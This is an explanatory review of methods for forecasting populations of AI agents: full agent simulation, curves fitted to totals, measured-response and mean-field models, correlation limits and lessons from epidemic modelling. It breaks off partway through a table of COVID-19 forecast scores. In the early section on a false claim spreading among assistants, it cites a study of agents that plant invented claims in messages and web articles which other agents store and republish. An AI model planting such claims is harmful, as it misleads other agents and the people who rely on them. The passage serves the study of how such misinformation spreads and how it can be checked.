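# Predicting Populations of AI Agents from Aggregate Statistics

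## Three ways to forecast a population of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) that takes actions over several steps, using tools, a memory or messages from others. Such agents increasingly deal with one another as well as with people. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. By early October, about 185,000 agents had posted or commented there, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026). Forecasting a population like this means predicting properties of the whole group, such as how many agents adopt a behaviour and whether it lasts. Epidemiologists and traffic engineers have long made such forecasts for people, often without modelling individual patients or drivers.

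Suppose that 10,000 AI assistants can read each other's posts, and a few of them post a false claim. What share of the 10,000 will have repeated it after 30 rounds of reading and posting? The claim can spread by several routes. The 2026 paper *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* describes agents that plant an invented claim in messages and web articles. Honest agents may accept it, store it in memory and publish their own articles, which other agents then find by searching. The claim can persist after the original campaign ends.

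A forecaster could run all 10,000 assistants and count the results. They could also fit a curve to the spread of earlier claims, or measure how a single assistant reacts to the claim and compute the population's behaviour from that.

### Simulating every agent

An agent-based model is a simulation that represents each member of a population and lets the members interact. A full simulation makes a new query to a language model for every decision by every agent. The forecaster needs the language model, the agents' prompts, a map of who reads whom and the starting state, but no record of past events. The output is the complete history of every agent, including the wording of its posts, from which the forecaster can compute any total.

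*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) calculates the cost of such a simulation by multiplying the number of agents, the number of periods, the calls per decision and the price of a call. With one call per assistant per round, the example takes 300,000 calls per run. The price of a call depends on how much the agent reads and writes. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), which simulated communities of about 16 agents, each agent used about 5,560 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill text) per step. At that rate, the example would use about 1.7 billion tokens. Simpler agents use far fewer tokens. In *GASim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report using 24.3 million tokens for a simulation with a language model behind each of 10,000 agents. At a much larger scale, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, ran 10 million agents through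 eight rounds of a public-opinion scenario, which took 80 million calls and 9.56 days.

Many large simulators reduce computation by limiting calls to a language model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that OASIS, a social-media simulator that supports up to a million agents, does not call a language model for every action. Zhou and colleagues use the language model for only 100 of their 10,000 agents and update the rest with a small neural network, which reduces token use to 61,771. The accuracy of these hybrids depends on how well the part that replaces the language model imitates it.

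### Fitting a curve to past totals

An aggregate model has variables that describe the population (shares, rates, flows) and none that describe its members. For the false claim, the simplest candidate is a standard epidemic equation. Let $x$ be the share of assistants currently repeating the claim, $b$ the rate at which a repeater wins over others, and $c$ the rate at which repeaters drop it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b\,x(1-x) - c\,x$$

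The ratio $b/c$ is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of agents that one affected agent passes a behaviour to while nearly all the others are still unaffected. If R is below 1, the behaviour dies out, and if R is above 1, the share of affected agents settles at $1 - 1/R$. The equation assumes a well-mixed population, in which any agent may meet any other or all agents see the same information.

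The forecaster needs only enough counts over time from earlier claims to estimate $b$ and $c$, not the prompts or even the name of the model. Solving the equation takes almost no compute. The output is a curve for the total and doesn't show which assistants are involved.

On Moltbook, extrapolating such curves would have failed for one statistic and worked for another. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week during the launch and then fell by more than a factor of ten, so a forecast extrapolated from the first weeks would have been badly wrong. Yet the rate of new comments on a post fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, and this pattern held for posts from each of seven months. A forecaster with only the launch data could not have told from these aggregates which of the two patterns would last.

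### Measuring one agent and computing the rest

A measured-response model replaces each language-model agent with its response function, the measured probability that the agent takes a particular action given what it is shown. In the clearest demonstration, *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) showed a language model a political post, told it that *m* of the *k* accounts it follows supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post, yes or no. They repeated this 200 times for each pair of *m* and *k* to measure the probability of sharing, *f(m, k)*. Here *k* is the agent's degree, its number of contacts in the network.

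With *f* in hand, the forecaster can rerun the simulation with a weighted coin toss in place of each query. The alternative is mean-field theory, an approximation in which each agent reacts to population averages instead of to particular other agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) writes it, for a well-mixed population of agents that meet in pairs, as

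$$\frac{dx_s}{dt} = -x_s + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_s(i,j)$$

Here $x_s$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state $s$, and $P_s(i,j)$ is the measured probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $s$ after meeting one in state $j$. The first term removes agents from state $s$ as they interact, and the double sum adds those that arrive there. The forecast doesn't use a language model after the measurement. The output includes shares over time and tipping points, which are parameter values or starting shares at which a small change switches the population to a different outcome. The coin-toss version also gives individual histories, but without the text.

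Baumann and Starnini checked their predictions against full simulations of 1,000 agents and found close agreement, including on tipping points, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The agreement is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. As Baumann and Starnini note, the measurement therefore captured everything that could influence a decision.

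The method also saves queries only for someone who wants many forecasts. The measurement took about two million queries per post. In the simulations, an agent decides at most once per contact, so one run on the densest network, with about six contacts per agent, needs at most about 6,000 queries. The measurement therefore used as many queries as 300 or more full runs. Most of those queries were needed to cover a few highly connected agents, because the number of pairs (*m, k*) grows with the square of the largest degree. In a network where no agent has more than 18 contacts, 34,200 queries would be enough.

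*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) cuts the cost further by assuming a shape for the response. It fits models with two to twelve parameters using a few hundred to a few thousand queries, for a few dollars in total. Whether such a simple model can stand in for the agents depends mainly on what each agent perceives.

### Why testing one agent is not enough

A micro quantity, such as the probability that an assistant repeats the claim after reading it, describes one agent. A macro quantity, such as the share of assistants that end up repeating it, describes the population. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the physics of public opinion, describes the statistical-physics approach as tracing regularities in macro quantities back to interactions among many simple individuals. The relation between the two levels can be very uneven.

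Suppose the site in the example shows each post to ten randomly chosen assistants, and an assistant has a 9 percent chance of repeating the claim each time it reads it, but repeats it at most once. Each repeater then produces 0.9 further repeaters on average, so R is 0.9, and a claim that starts with one assistant spreads to about ten on average. If the probability is 11 percent, R is 1.1. The claim still dies out early about four times in five, but otherwise it spreads to about 1,800 of the 10,000 assistants. A safety test of a single assistant could easily miss this difference, because with 200 queries the standard error of an estimate near 10 percent is about two percentage points, as large as the gap between the two probabilities.

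Interaction can also change agents' answers. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had groups of 32 agents vote on a question, then exchange messages for eight rounds, voting again after each round. With two of the four language models, an initial majority weakened or flipped in 11 to 12 percent of groups. A test of isolated agents would miss these changes because it would give only the vote before any messages.

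### What "better" can mean

One forecast can be more accurate than another for a single trajectory but less accurate for the distribution of outcomes. El and colleagues fitted a measured-response model to their groups and scored it on a scale where copying each agent's last opinion would score 50 out of 100 for the next step. Their model scored 75 to 86 when predicting one round ahead from the true current state. It scored 61 to 77 in a rollout, which forecasts the whole trajectory from its starting state without correction. Yet the predicted mix of group outcomes (such as majority holds, majority flips or group stays split) was off by only about three to five percentage points per category on average.

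Part of the gap is irreducible. When the researchers reran a group with the same agents, network and question, the outcome often changed. Even a full simulation gives only one possible outcome per run, so estimating the odds requires many runs.

The fall from one step to a whole rollout has a simple mechanism, because each round starts from the errors of the last. Itkin gives a standard bound. If the model errs by at most ε per step and multiplies existing errors by at most *L*, the error after *T* steps is at most

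$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

With an error of one point per step, the bound after 20 rounds is below 5 points when *L* is 0.8, approaches 20 points as *L* approaches 1, and is 57 points when *L* is 1.1. A model that predicts the next step very well may therefore be useless for predicting a month ahead if the population is in a phase that amplifies small differences.

A forecast can also be accurate for the population without being accurate for its members. The method of Zheng and colleagues queries selected representatives in each round and assigns their answers to similar agents. With 10,000 agents, the resulting distribution of opinions was very close to that of a full simulation (a divergence of 0.014, where 0 means identical), but a third of the agents held a different opinion from their counterparts in the full run. The method therefore suits someone who wants to know what share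 of assistants repeat a claim, but not someone who needs to know which assistants to inspect. With 10 million agents, it needed 381 times fewer calls than the full simulation but was only about nine times faster, because sorting and processing the agents took most of the time.

Forecasting methods can also be tested on conditions they were not fitted to. El and colleagues fitted their model on random networks and tested it on three other kinds. For one language model, scores one round ahead stayed between 85 and 98, while rollout scores ranged from 60 to 89. A curve fitted to totals has no network term that the forecaster could adjust when the network changes.

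Operators often care most about whether an intervention would help, such as removing the accounts that planted the claim or hiding how many others have repeated it. In the epidemic equation, removing accounts lowers $x$, but the equation does not represent the articles and memories those accounts leave behind. Hiding the counts would change $b$ by an amount that cannot be estimated from past totals. Economists have long complained that fitted models fail in this way when policy changes. In a full simulation, the forecaster edits the prompt and runs the simulation again. With a measured response, the forecaster repeats the measurement under the new display and recomputes the forecast, which Baumann and Starnini propose but did not try.

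### How AI agents differ from people

Researchers can rarely measure a person's response to social surroundings directly, but they can ask a language model the same question 200 times, then change one number and ask again, without one query affecting the next unless they want it to. Baumann and Starnini add that a language model responds to a prompt in the same way whether it is being measured or is taking part in a population, whereas people may act differently in a laboratory. Most of the large simulators described above use language models to imitate people, and the imitation may be poor, but a simulation of AI assistants can use the same model that the assistants run on. The advantage shrinks when the forecaster lacks the assistants' real prompts and memories, as an outsider usually does.

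Many agents are copies of one model, and often relatively few people run them. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz that traced Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human operators. Averaging over a human crowd partly cancels out individual quirks, but if 10,000 copies share a tendency to believe a certain kind of claim, averaging over them won't remove it. Copies can still act differently, since each may have its own instructions and history.

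An update can change all the copies of a model at once, and even a change of settings may do so. Itkin measured how one language model made household decisions and put the fitted responses into a simulated economy. The correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.43 when the model answered directly and −0.73 when the prompt asked it to reason first, given the same figures. Related models under a reasoning prompt gave −0.78 and −0.84. After such a change, a curve fitted to past totals still describes the old population. The forecaster can repeat the queries on the new model immediately, even before its release, while new totals accumulate only once the new agents are at work.

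## When an average is enough: the theory

Suppose that each of the 10,000 assistants repeats the false claim with probability *p* = 0.1, whatever the others do. About 1,000 will repeat it, and by the law of large numbers the share of repeaters will probably be very close to 10 percent. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where *N* is the number of agents. That is 0.3 percentage points here, so about 19 times in 20 the share will lie between 9.4 and 10.6 percent. The forecaster needs only the average probability, even if the assistants differ. If half of them have a probability of 5 percent and the other half 15 percent, the share is no harder to predict.

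### Correlation sets a limit

The trouble starts when assistants tend to err together. Let *r* be the correlation between any two assistants' decisions. The variance of the number of repeaters is the sum of *N* individual variances, each $p(1-p)$, and $N(N-1)$ covariances, each $r\,p(1-p)$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the share:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share}) = p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) r\right]$$

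As *N* grows, the first term in the brackets vanishes and the second approaches *r*. If *r* is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 6.7 percentage points, the same as for about 20 independent assistants, and even a population of a million would not lower it. A correlation of just 0.001, too small to notice by watching two assistants, raises the standard deviation from 0.3 points to 1 point.

If *N* agents have correlation *r*, the effective number of independent agents is $N/(1+(N-1)r)$. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which comes from Leslie Kish, for samples that contain clusters of similar people. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives similar limits for combining estimates whose errors are related. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies Kish's formula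 to language-model agents, whose measured correlations can be very high, and examines how *r* changes as a team grows. If *r* stays constant, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, but if *r* falls in proportion to 1/*N*, the effective number grows in proportion to *N*.

A constant *r* usually points to a common cause that the forecaster doesn't know yet. Suppose the claim's wording is equally likely to be clumsy or persuasive, and each assistant repeats the claim with probability 3 percent if the wording is clumsy and 17 percent if it is persuasive. The assistants act independently once the wording is fixed, but for a forecaster who hasn't seen it, *r* is about 0.05 and the standard deviation is 7 points. If the forecaster reads the claim and measures one assistant's response to it, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points or less.

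The joint behaviour of any very large population of interchangeable members is a mixture like the one in this example, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti that Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended. The members act independently given some shared but uncertain probabilities. Delgadino, Gvalani and colleagues (2021) use the theorem in *Phase transitions, logarithmic Sobolev inequalities, and uniform-in-time propagation of chaos* to describe the limit of large systems of interacting particles.

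### Agents that follow the majority

Interaction can create correlation even without a common cause. Suppose that in each round every assistant takes a position, +1 for the claim or −1 against it, after seeing the population's average position *m* from the round before. An even split gives *m* = 0, and 60 percent in favour gives *m* = 0.2. Let the probability of choosing +1 be

$$P(+1 \mid m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bm}}$$

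where *b* measures how strongly an assistant follows the majority. At *b* = 0 the assistant tosses a fair coin. The curve is a standard choice for two-way decisions, and language models' measured majority-following has the same shape, as Itkin confirmed. An assistant's expected position is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1:

$$\frac{1-e^{-2bm}}{1+e^{-2bm}} = \tanh(bm)$$

All the assistants see the same *m* and then choose independently, so the law of large numbers applies within the round. The next average is tanh(*bm*), with a random error of at most about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The population settles where the average reproduces itself:

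$$m = \tanh(bm)$$

Independence is harder to justify when agents meet in pairs, because talking makes the two agents' states depend on each other. Mathematicians then have to prove that this dependence stays negligible in a large population, a property known as propagation of chaos ("chaos" here means statistical independence). Gottlieb's *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos* traces the idea to Mark Kac's models of gases. A system of particles is chaotic if any fixed number of them become independent as the total number grows, and it propagates chaos if starting out chaotic ensures that it remains so. The population's shares then follow a deterministic equation, such as the pairwise equation given earlier, but only in large populations. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, for instance, simulations matched the mean-field predictions above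 a critical population size.

One of Gottlieb's examples of failure applies to the false claim. Suppose one repeater converts everybody in one step. A population without repeaters stays at zero, while a population with one repeater goes to 100 percent. As the population grows, one repeater's share of it approaches zero, so no equation written in shares can distinguish the two cases. A milder form of this problem affects the claim with an R of 1.1, which usually dies out early even though the epidemic equation always predicts growth.

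### The tipping point

For positive *m*, tanh(*bm*) is always smaller than *bm*. At *b* = 0.8, every round shrinks the majority by at least a fifth, and only *m* = 0 solves the equation. A population that starts at *m* = 0.5, with 75 percent on one side, moves to 0.38, then 0.29, then 0.23, and ends near an even split. At *b* = 1.2, a small majority grows by almost a fifth per round at first, then more slowly as the curve flattens. The population settles near *m* = 0.66 or *m* = −0.66, with 83 percent on one side. An even split still solves the equation, but the slightest imbalance moves the population away from it. Itkin proves that the even split is stable if *b* is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1, and that when *b* is just above 1, the settled majority is about $\sqrt{3(b-1)}$.

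Because of the square root, small errors in *b* greatly change the forecast when *b* is near 1. Raising *b* from 1.00 to 1.01 moves the settled majority from 0 to 0.17, whereas raising it from 1.50 to 1.51 moves it by only 0.004. An estimate of *b* accurate to one percent is therefore nearly useless at *b* = 1, though it is more than enough at 1.5.

Random deviations also last longer there. Close to an even split, each round multiplies a deviation by *b*, so the deviation halves in about three rounds at *b* = 0.8 but takes nearly 14 at *b* = 0.95. New deviations arrive before the old ones fade, which raises the variance of *m* from $1/N$ to about $1/[N(1-b^2)]$. With 10,000 assistants and *b* = 0.95, the standard deviation of the share is 1.6 points instead of 0.5, the same as for about 975 independent assistants. At any fixed *b* below 1, this kind of correlation falls in proportion to 1/*N*,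 so a larger population is still more predictable.

Above the tipping point, the hard part is forecasting which side wins. In an evenly split population of 10,000, chance alone typically puts around 5,050 assistants on one side instead of 5,000. At *b* = 1.2, this imbalance is enough to move that side most of the way to an 83 percent share within about 30 rounds. Once the population has settled, each round shrinks small deviations to 68 percent of their size, so forecasting is easy again.

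A large population can also be less stable than a small one if a majority vote controls something that its members react to. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) studies populations that vote to revise a shared rule, which then changes what they experience before the next vote. Averaging more independent votes makes the average more precise, so when only the winning side counts, a small bias is more likely to decide the result, and the strength of the collective reaction grows as $\sqrt{N}$. In McCaul's example, a disturbance dies away in a population of 51, but in a population of 249 the rule reverses at every vote. A longer interval between votes restores stability. The reversals are regular enough to forecast, but only with a model that includes the feedback.

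### The exact condition for an aggregate model

The forecaster can update every agent and then average, or average first and then update the average. An aggregate model is exact if both routes always give the same result. Let $\Phi$ be the update of all the agents, $P$ the operation that reduces the full state to the aggregate, and $\hat\Phi$ the aggregate model. The condition is

$$P\,\Phi = \hat\Phi\,P$$

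Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, use the largest gap between the two routes over the states of interest to measure how far a model falls short. The gap can be positive in every finite population and still shrink to zero as the population grows, as it does for the majority-followers.

Even with four assistants, an average can be too little information for a forecast. Suppose the assistants are arranged in a ring, two of them hold the claim, and in each round one random assistant copies one of its two neighbours, chosen at random. The number of holders changes in the next round with probability 1/2 if the two holders are adjacent, and with certainty if they are opposite each other, so the count alone cannot determine how likely a change is. If the assistant instead copies one of the other three at random, the probability is 2/3 in both arrangements,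 and the forecaster needs only the count.

The general rule is a theorem by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives a current statement of it. The theorem applies when the detailed states are sorted into groups, for example by the number of holders. The sequence of groups is a Markov chain (a process whose next step depends only on its present state) from every possible start if and only if all the detailed states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each other group.

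The ring is a small case of the voter model, a standard model of opinion in which agents copy random neighbours. *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (Banisch, Lima and Araújo, 2012) applies the theorem to this model and finds that the count is an exact aggregate only if every pair of agents is equally likely to meet. Otherwise the next count depends on earlier counts as well as the current one, possibly infinitely far back, because earlier counts give information about which agents hold which opinion. If agents are interchangeable within each community, a separate count for each community is again exact. If no agents are interchangeable, there is no exact aggregate, and the forecaster has to accept an approximation or track every agent.

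Some systems have exact aggregates even though there is no shortcut to predicting their details. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 simplest cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Each automaton is a row of cells with values 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and its two neighbours'. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and searched for a way to reduce each block to one value that met the condition exactly. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation, so there is no general shortcut to predicting its details. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule under which solid stretches of 1s shrink steadily.

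Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for any quantity that was predictable, while someone forecasting AI agents usually starts with a particular question. For rule 110, the simplest aggregate is of little use. It tracks a pattern that can occur only in the starting row, so the forecast is always that the pattern will be gone after one step. For 16 rules the search found nothing, and the researchers could not tell whether more computing power would have helped. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every automaton has an exact aggregate at a large enough scale. These automata are far simpler than language-model agents, so although the result shows that a system with unpredictable details can have a predictable aggregate, it doesn't show that a given population of agents has one.

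### What each agent perceives

Nobody can check the exact condition state by state for a population of language-model agents. Itkin instead sorts populations by what each agent perceives and predicts, for each class, how the error of a model that uses a single average changes with *N*.

| What each agent reacts to | Error of a model with one average | What a better model needs |
|---|---|---|
| One signal that everyone sees | Falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ | Nothing more |
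| A signal that only its community sees | Stays at a floor as *N* grows | An average for each community |
| Its neighbours in a network | Depends on the agents' degrees, not on *N* | Joint behaviour of pairs of neighbours |

When all agents respond to one global signal, the population average, that average is enough to predict its own next value in a large population. Let each agent's next state be $a x_i + f(g) + \text{noise}$, where $x_i$ is its present state, $a$ is a constant, $g$ is the population average and $f$ is the response. Averaging over all $N$ agents gives $a g + f(g)$ plus the average noise, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The shape of $f$ doesn't matter, because every agent applies it to the same $g$.

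If each community sees its own version of the signal, all its members share the same misperception. Ten thousand assistants in five communities then provide only five independent readings. Adding members to each community does not reduce the error, which falls only as the number of communities *B* rises, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$ if the response is close to a straight line. When agents react to their neighbours, a single average leaves out who is connected to whom. Itkin tested this on simulated epidemics. The one-average model was accurate when everyone could infect everyone, but it failed near the tipping point on a real Facebook network. All three predicted error trends held on further networks that were not used to set up the method.

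The choice of feed can move a population from one class to another. OASIS, a social-media simulator, can show all its agents the same leaderboard of popular posts or give each community a feed that matches its interests. Itkin rebuilt both versions, fitting the agents' responses to decisions made by the language model DeepSeek. The error almost vanished with the leaderboard but did not fall below a certain level with the interest feed. For the 10,000 assistants, the site's recommendation system may therefore matter more than their number.

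### Curved responses and memory

Private misperceptions cancel out if the response is a straight line, but they may not if it is curved. Suppose an assistant's probability of repeating the claim is the square of the share of repeaters it perceives. The true share is 0.2, but half the assistants perceive 0.1 and the other half 0.3. The average perception is correct, and a one-average model predicts that $0.2^2$, or 4 percent, will repeat the claim. The actual figure is 5 percent, the average of 1 percent for the first half and 9 percent for the second.

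This bias is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a curved function generally differs from the function of the average. For small misperceptions with variance $\sigma^2$, the bias is about $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(g)\,\sigma^2$, where $f''$ measures how sharply the response bends. More agents do not reduce it. Itkin calculates the population size at which the random part of the misperception error has fallen to the size of the bias:

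$$N^* \approx \frac{4 f'(g)^2}{f''(g)^2 \sigma^2}$$

In the example $N^*$ is 16. Beyond that size, the misperception error soon levels off at one percentage point.

Memory also breaks the condition, because two agents that see the same thing today may react differently if they saw different things before. Itkin measured this effect by giving DeepSeek controlled histories of past interactions and recording how much its attitude changed. The latest interaction closed 27 percent of the gap between the model's attitude and its partner's, and earlier interactions had 47 percent as much influence as the latest one. Most of that earlier influence came from the last few interactions, so an aggregate model would need to carry only a short history. The pairwise equation given earlier does this by tracking the share of agents in each memory state.

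A single average can fail completely when agents have both local contacts and long memory. Itkin places AgentSociety, a simulated city of more than 10,000 language-model agents, in this class. If its agents split into two opposed camps, their average opinion is zero, so a model that tracks only the average shows no polarisation. A model that tracked pairs of neighbours and included memory reproduced the split, and most of the split disappeared when Itkin removed the memory. Itkin treats the total error as roughly the sum of contributions from interaction, memory and curvature, but calls this a heuristic and has no proof of it outside simple cases.

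### A test on DeepSeek's responses

Itkin also tested the classification on DeepSeek's decisions about working and spending in a simulated economy. Populations built from the fitted responses received one global signal, a separate signal for each agent or a separate signal for each community. The average signal was the same throughout, and the private and community signals varied equally around it. Itkin had made five predictions:

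- the error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with a global signal;
- it does the same with private signals;
- it stays flat in *N* with community signals;
- that flat error falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$;
- a model with one average per community removes it.

All five held for spending, where the response was nearly a straight line. For work, where the response levels off, two failed. With private signals, the error stayed at 0.018 as the number of agents rose from 100 to 3,200, instead of shrinking. With community signals, going from 5 communities to 80 cut the error by a factor of only 1.93 instead of the expected 4.

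Itkin later traced both failures to curvature. The bias computed from the fitted response is also 0.018, which implies a reduction by a factor of about 2.0 instead of 4, with no further adjustment. The formula for $N^*$ gives about 29 agents for work and about 25,000 for spending, which explains why only the spending error kept falling. Itkin proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it accounts for two separate numbers with one measured quantity.

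A wider replication used 13 sets of decisions from models by DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In 12 of them, the error vanished with a global signal, stayed at a floor with community signals and fell sharply when each community had its own average. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, for which community averages reduced the error by less than the factor of two that Itkin had required. Private errors averaged out for only some models, depending on the curvature of their responses. The population size at which the error stopped falling ranged from about 140 to about 100,000. The formula had given 29 for the DeepSeek data that produced the figure of 140, so a forecaster should trust $N^*$ only to within a factor of ten.

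The tests used populations of fitted responses, so much of the agreement follows from the mathematics. The empirical finding is that the classification applies to responses from several companies' models. The tests do not establish whether the fitted responses match what the models would do in live interaction. Itkin also acknowledges filing the predictions in the project's repository together with the results, so outsiders cannot confirm which came first.

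### Errors over many rounds

The classification covers the error of a single round. Over a longer forecast, errors build up as described earlier. If the growth factor *L* is above 1, the one-round error is a fair guide for only about 1/ln *L* rounds, according to Itkin. For majority-followers near an even split, *L* equals *b*, so this is five or six rounds at *b* = 1.2 and about ten at *b* = 1.1.

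Over very long periods, a population with two stable outcomes can depart from its mean-field forecast. At *b* = 1.2, the equation predicts that a population settled at 0.66 will stay there for ever, but a finite population will eventually cross to −0.66 by chance. With 10,000 assistants, a crossing is improbable enough to ignore, though in a group of 20 it may happen within an ordinary run. Delgadino and colleagues study this mismatch for particles that move continuously under random noise. They prove that the mean-field approximation stays accurate for all time under certain conditions, and present evidence that the natural obstacle to this is phase transitions, the physicists' term for tipping points of this kind.

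## What epidemics and road traffic show about aggregate models

Human populations seldom satisfy the exact condition for an aggregate model, because people differ, mostly meet the same few others, and change their habits when they are afraid. Epidemiologists and traffic engineers have still relied on aggregate models for decades, and both have compared them with models that represent every person or car.

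### The standard epidemic model

In the epidemic equation given earlier, an assistant that drops the claim can pick it up again. Many infections instead leave people immune, at least for a while. The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model therefore divides the population into three groups, with shares $s$ (susceptible), $i$ (infected) and $z$ (recovered):

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma i$$

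Here $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others while nearly everyone is susceptible, $\gamma$ is the recovery rate, and the reproduction number R is $\beta/\gamma$. The three right-hand sides add up to zero because people only move between groups.

The share of people who are ever infected, called the final size, follows from a short argument in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*. If a share $x$ of $N$ people catch the disease and each passes it on R times, counting contacts with people who have already had it, there are $RxN$ transmissions, or $Rx$ per person. In a well-mixed population they land at random, so a person escapes all of them with probability $e^{-Rx}$. The people who escape are the ones who stay susceptible:

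$$1 - x = e^{-Rx}$$

For R = 2, putting $x = 1$ into the right-hand side gives a new $x$ of 0.865. Repeating the step gives 0.823, 0.807 and 0.801, and the values settle at 0.797, so about 80 percent of the population catches the disease. For R = 1.1 the share is 17.6 percent, which is the source of the figure of 1,800 assistants in the earlier example.

*Epidemic interventions* (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021) points out that $s + i - \ln(s)/R$ stays constant throughout an epidemic. This gives the height of the peak without solving for time. For R = 2, infections peak when half the population is still susceptible and 15 percent is infected. Gog presented results of this kind to the British government's scientific advisers in February 2020 as a check on much larger simulations. One of those simulations predicted that social distancing would cut total infections by 23 percent at an R of 2.2.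 The simple model gives a similar fall if distancing reduces transmission by about 30 percent, so the prediction was plausible.

### Equations against simulated people

To find out how much the well-mixed assumption matters, Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, ran epidemic equations and an agent-based model with the same parameters. Their equations add a fourth group, for people who have caught the disease but have no symptoms yet. The simulated population had 200 people, and R was about 4.1. The researchers used five contact networks:

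- one in which everybody can meet everybody;
- a random network;
- a small-world network, which consists of tight clusters with a few long-range links;
- a scale-free network, in which a few people have very many contacts;
- a ring on which people meet only their ten nearest neighbours.

They ran each network 1,000 times with identical people and 1,000 times with people whose contact rates varied.

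The equations predicted timing best. In all ten conditions, their peak day fell within the range that covered 95 percent of the simulated epidemics. Their peak height fell within the corresponding range in every network except the small-world network and the ring, but their final size did so in only three of the ten conditions. With varied people in the scale-free network, the equations predicted that 98 percent would catch the disease, while 95 percent of the simulations ended between 1 and 92 percent. People with many contacts catch the disease early and recover, and those who remain have too few contacts to keep it spreading.

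Falling within the 95 percent range is a lenient test, because the ranges are wide. In the same condition, the equations predicted a peak on day 48 and the simulations peaked on day 44 on average, but individual simulations peaked anywhere from day 4 to day 75. Knowing this range would help an official preparing for a single outbreak much more than correcting the four-day error, but the equations do not provide it. The equations also cannot produce an epidemic that dies out by chance, as 2 to 7 percent of the simulated ones did in most networks.

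Epidemiologists fit their equations to case counts. Rahmandad and Sterman imitated this by treating 2,000 of the simulated epidemics as real data. The fitted equations typically explained more than 98.5 percent of the variation in cumulative cases, even on networks that violated the equations' assumptions. However, achieving this fit distorted the parameters. Clustered contacts slow an epidemic and reduce its final size, and equations without a network can match this only with a lower R. A close fit to past totals is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism or will correctly predict the effect of an intervention.

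The researchers also simulated emergency measures that cut contacts as cases rose. In the scale-free network, the measures reduced the epidemic's final size by 75 percentage points when people were identical and by 59 when they varied. A government using the simpler model might therefore choose wrongly if the measures were only just worthwhile. Yet the reduction in contacts affected the final size far more than the choice of model did, lowering it from 98 to 19 percent in the equations. A modeller with limited time may gain more by including people's reactions to the epidemic than by representing each person separately.

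A dispute about smallpox shows that a difference in inputs can easily look like a difference in method. One group used equations and concluded that, after a bioterror attack, vaccinating a whole city would save more lives than tracing and vaccinating contacts. Another group used an agent-based model and concluded the opposite. Rahmandad and Sterman recount that when the first group put the second group's parameters into its equations, it closely reproduced the agent-based results.

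*Comparing large-scale computational approaches to epidemic modeling* (Ajelli, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2010) makes a similar comparison for a flu pandemic in Italy. Its agent-based model places 57 million simulated Italians in households, schools and workplaces. The other model, GLEaM, divides the country into 39 areas linked by commuting and air travel, and treats people of the same age group in the same area as interchangeable. Both models use the same disease parameters and imported cases.

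The two national peaks were usually two to four days apart, but GLEaM's epidemics were larger. They reached 36 percent of the population at an R of 1.5, compared with 26 percent in the other model, and 56 percent compared with 49 at an R of 2.3. The gap was widest among people over 60, whose households and working lives differ most from the average. At the lower R, GLEaM's epidemic reached 28 percent of them, compared with 16 percent in the other model. *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease* (2022) found a similar bias after averaging over households and social mixing. One average per area was enough to forecast when the epidemic would peak, but not how many people it would reach. Ajelli and colleagues did not test either model on a real pandemic, and they expect the true size to lie between the two estimates.

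### How forecasts scored in a real pandemic

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up with a university laboratory, collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, made one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. The score penalises forecast ranges that are wide or that miss the outcome. The paper compared each model with a baseline that predicts the same number of deaths as last week.

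| Forecast | Method | Error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combines the eligible models | 0.61 |
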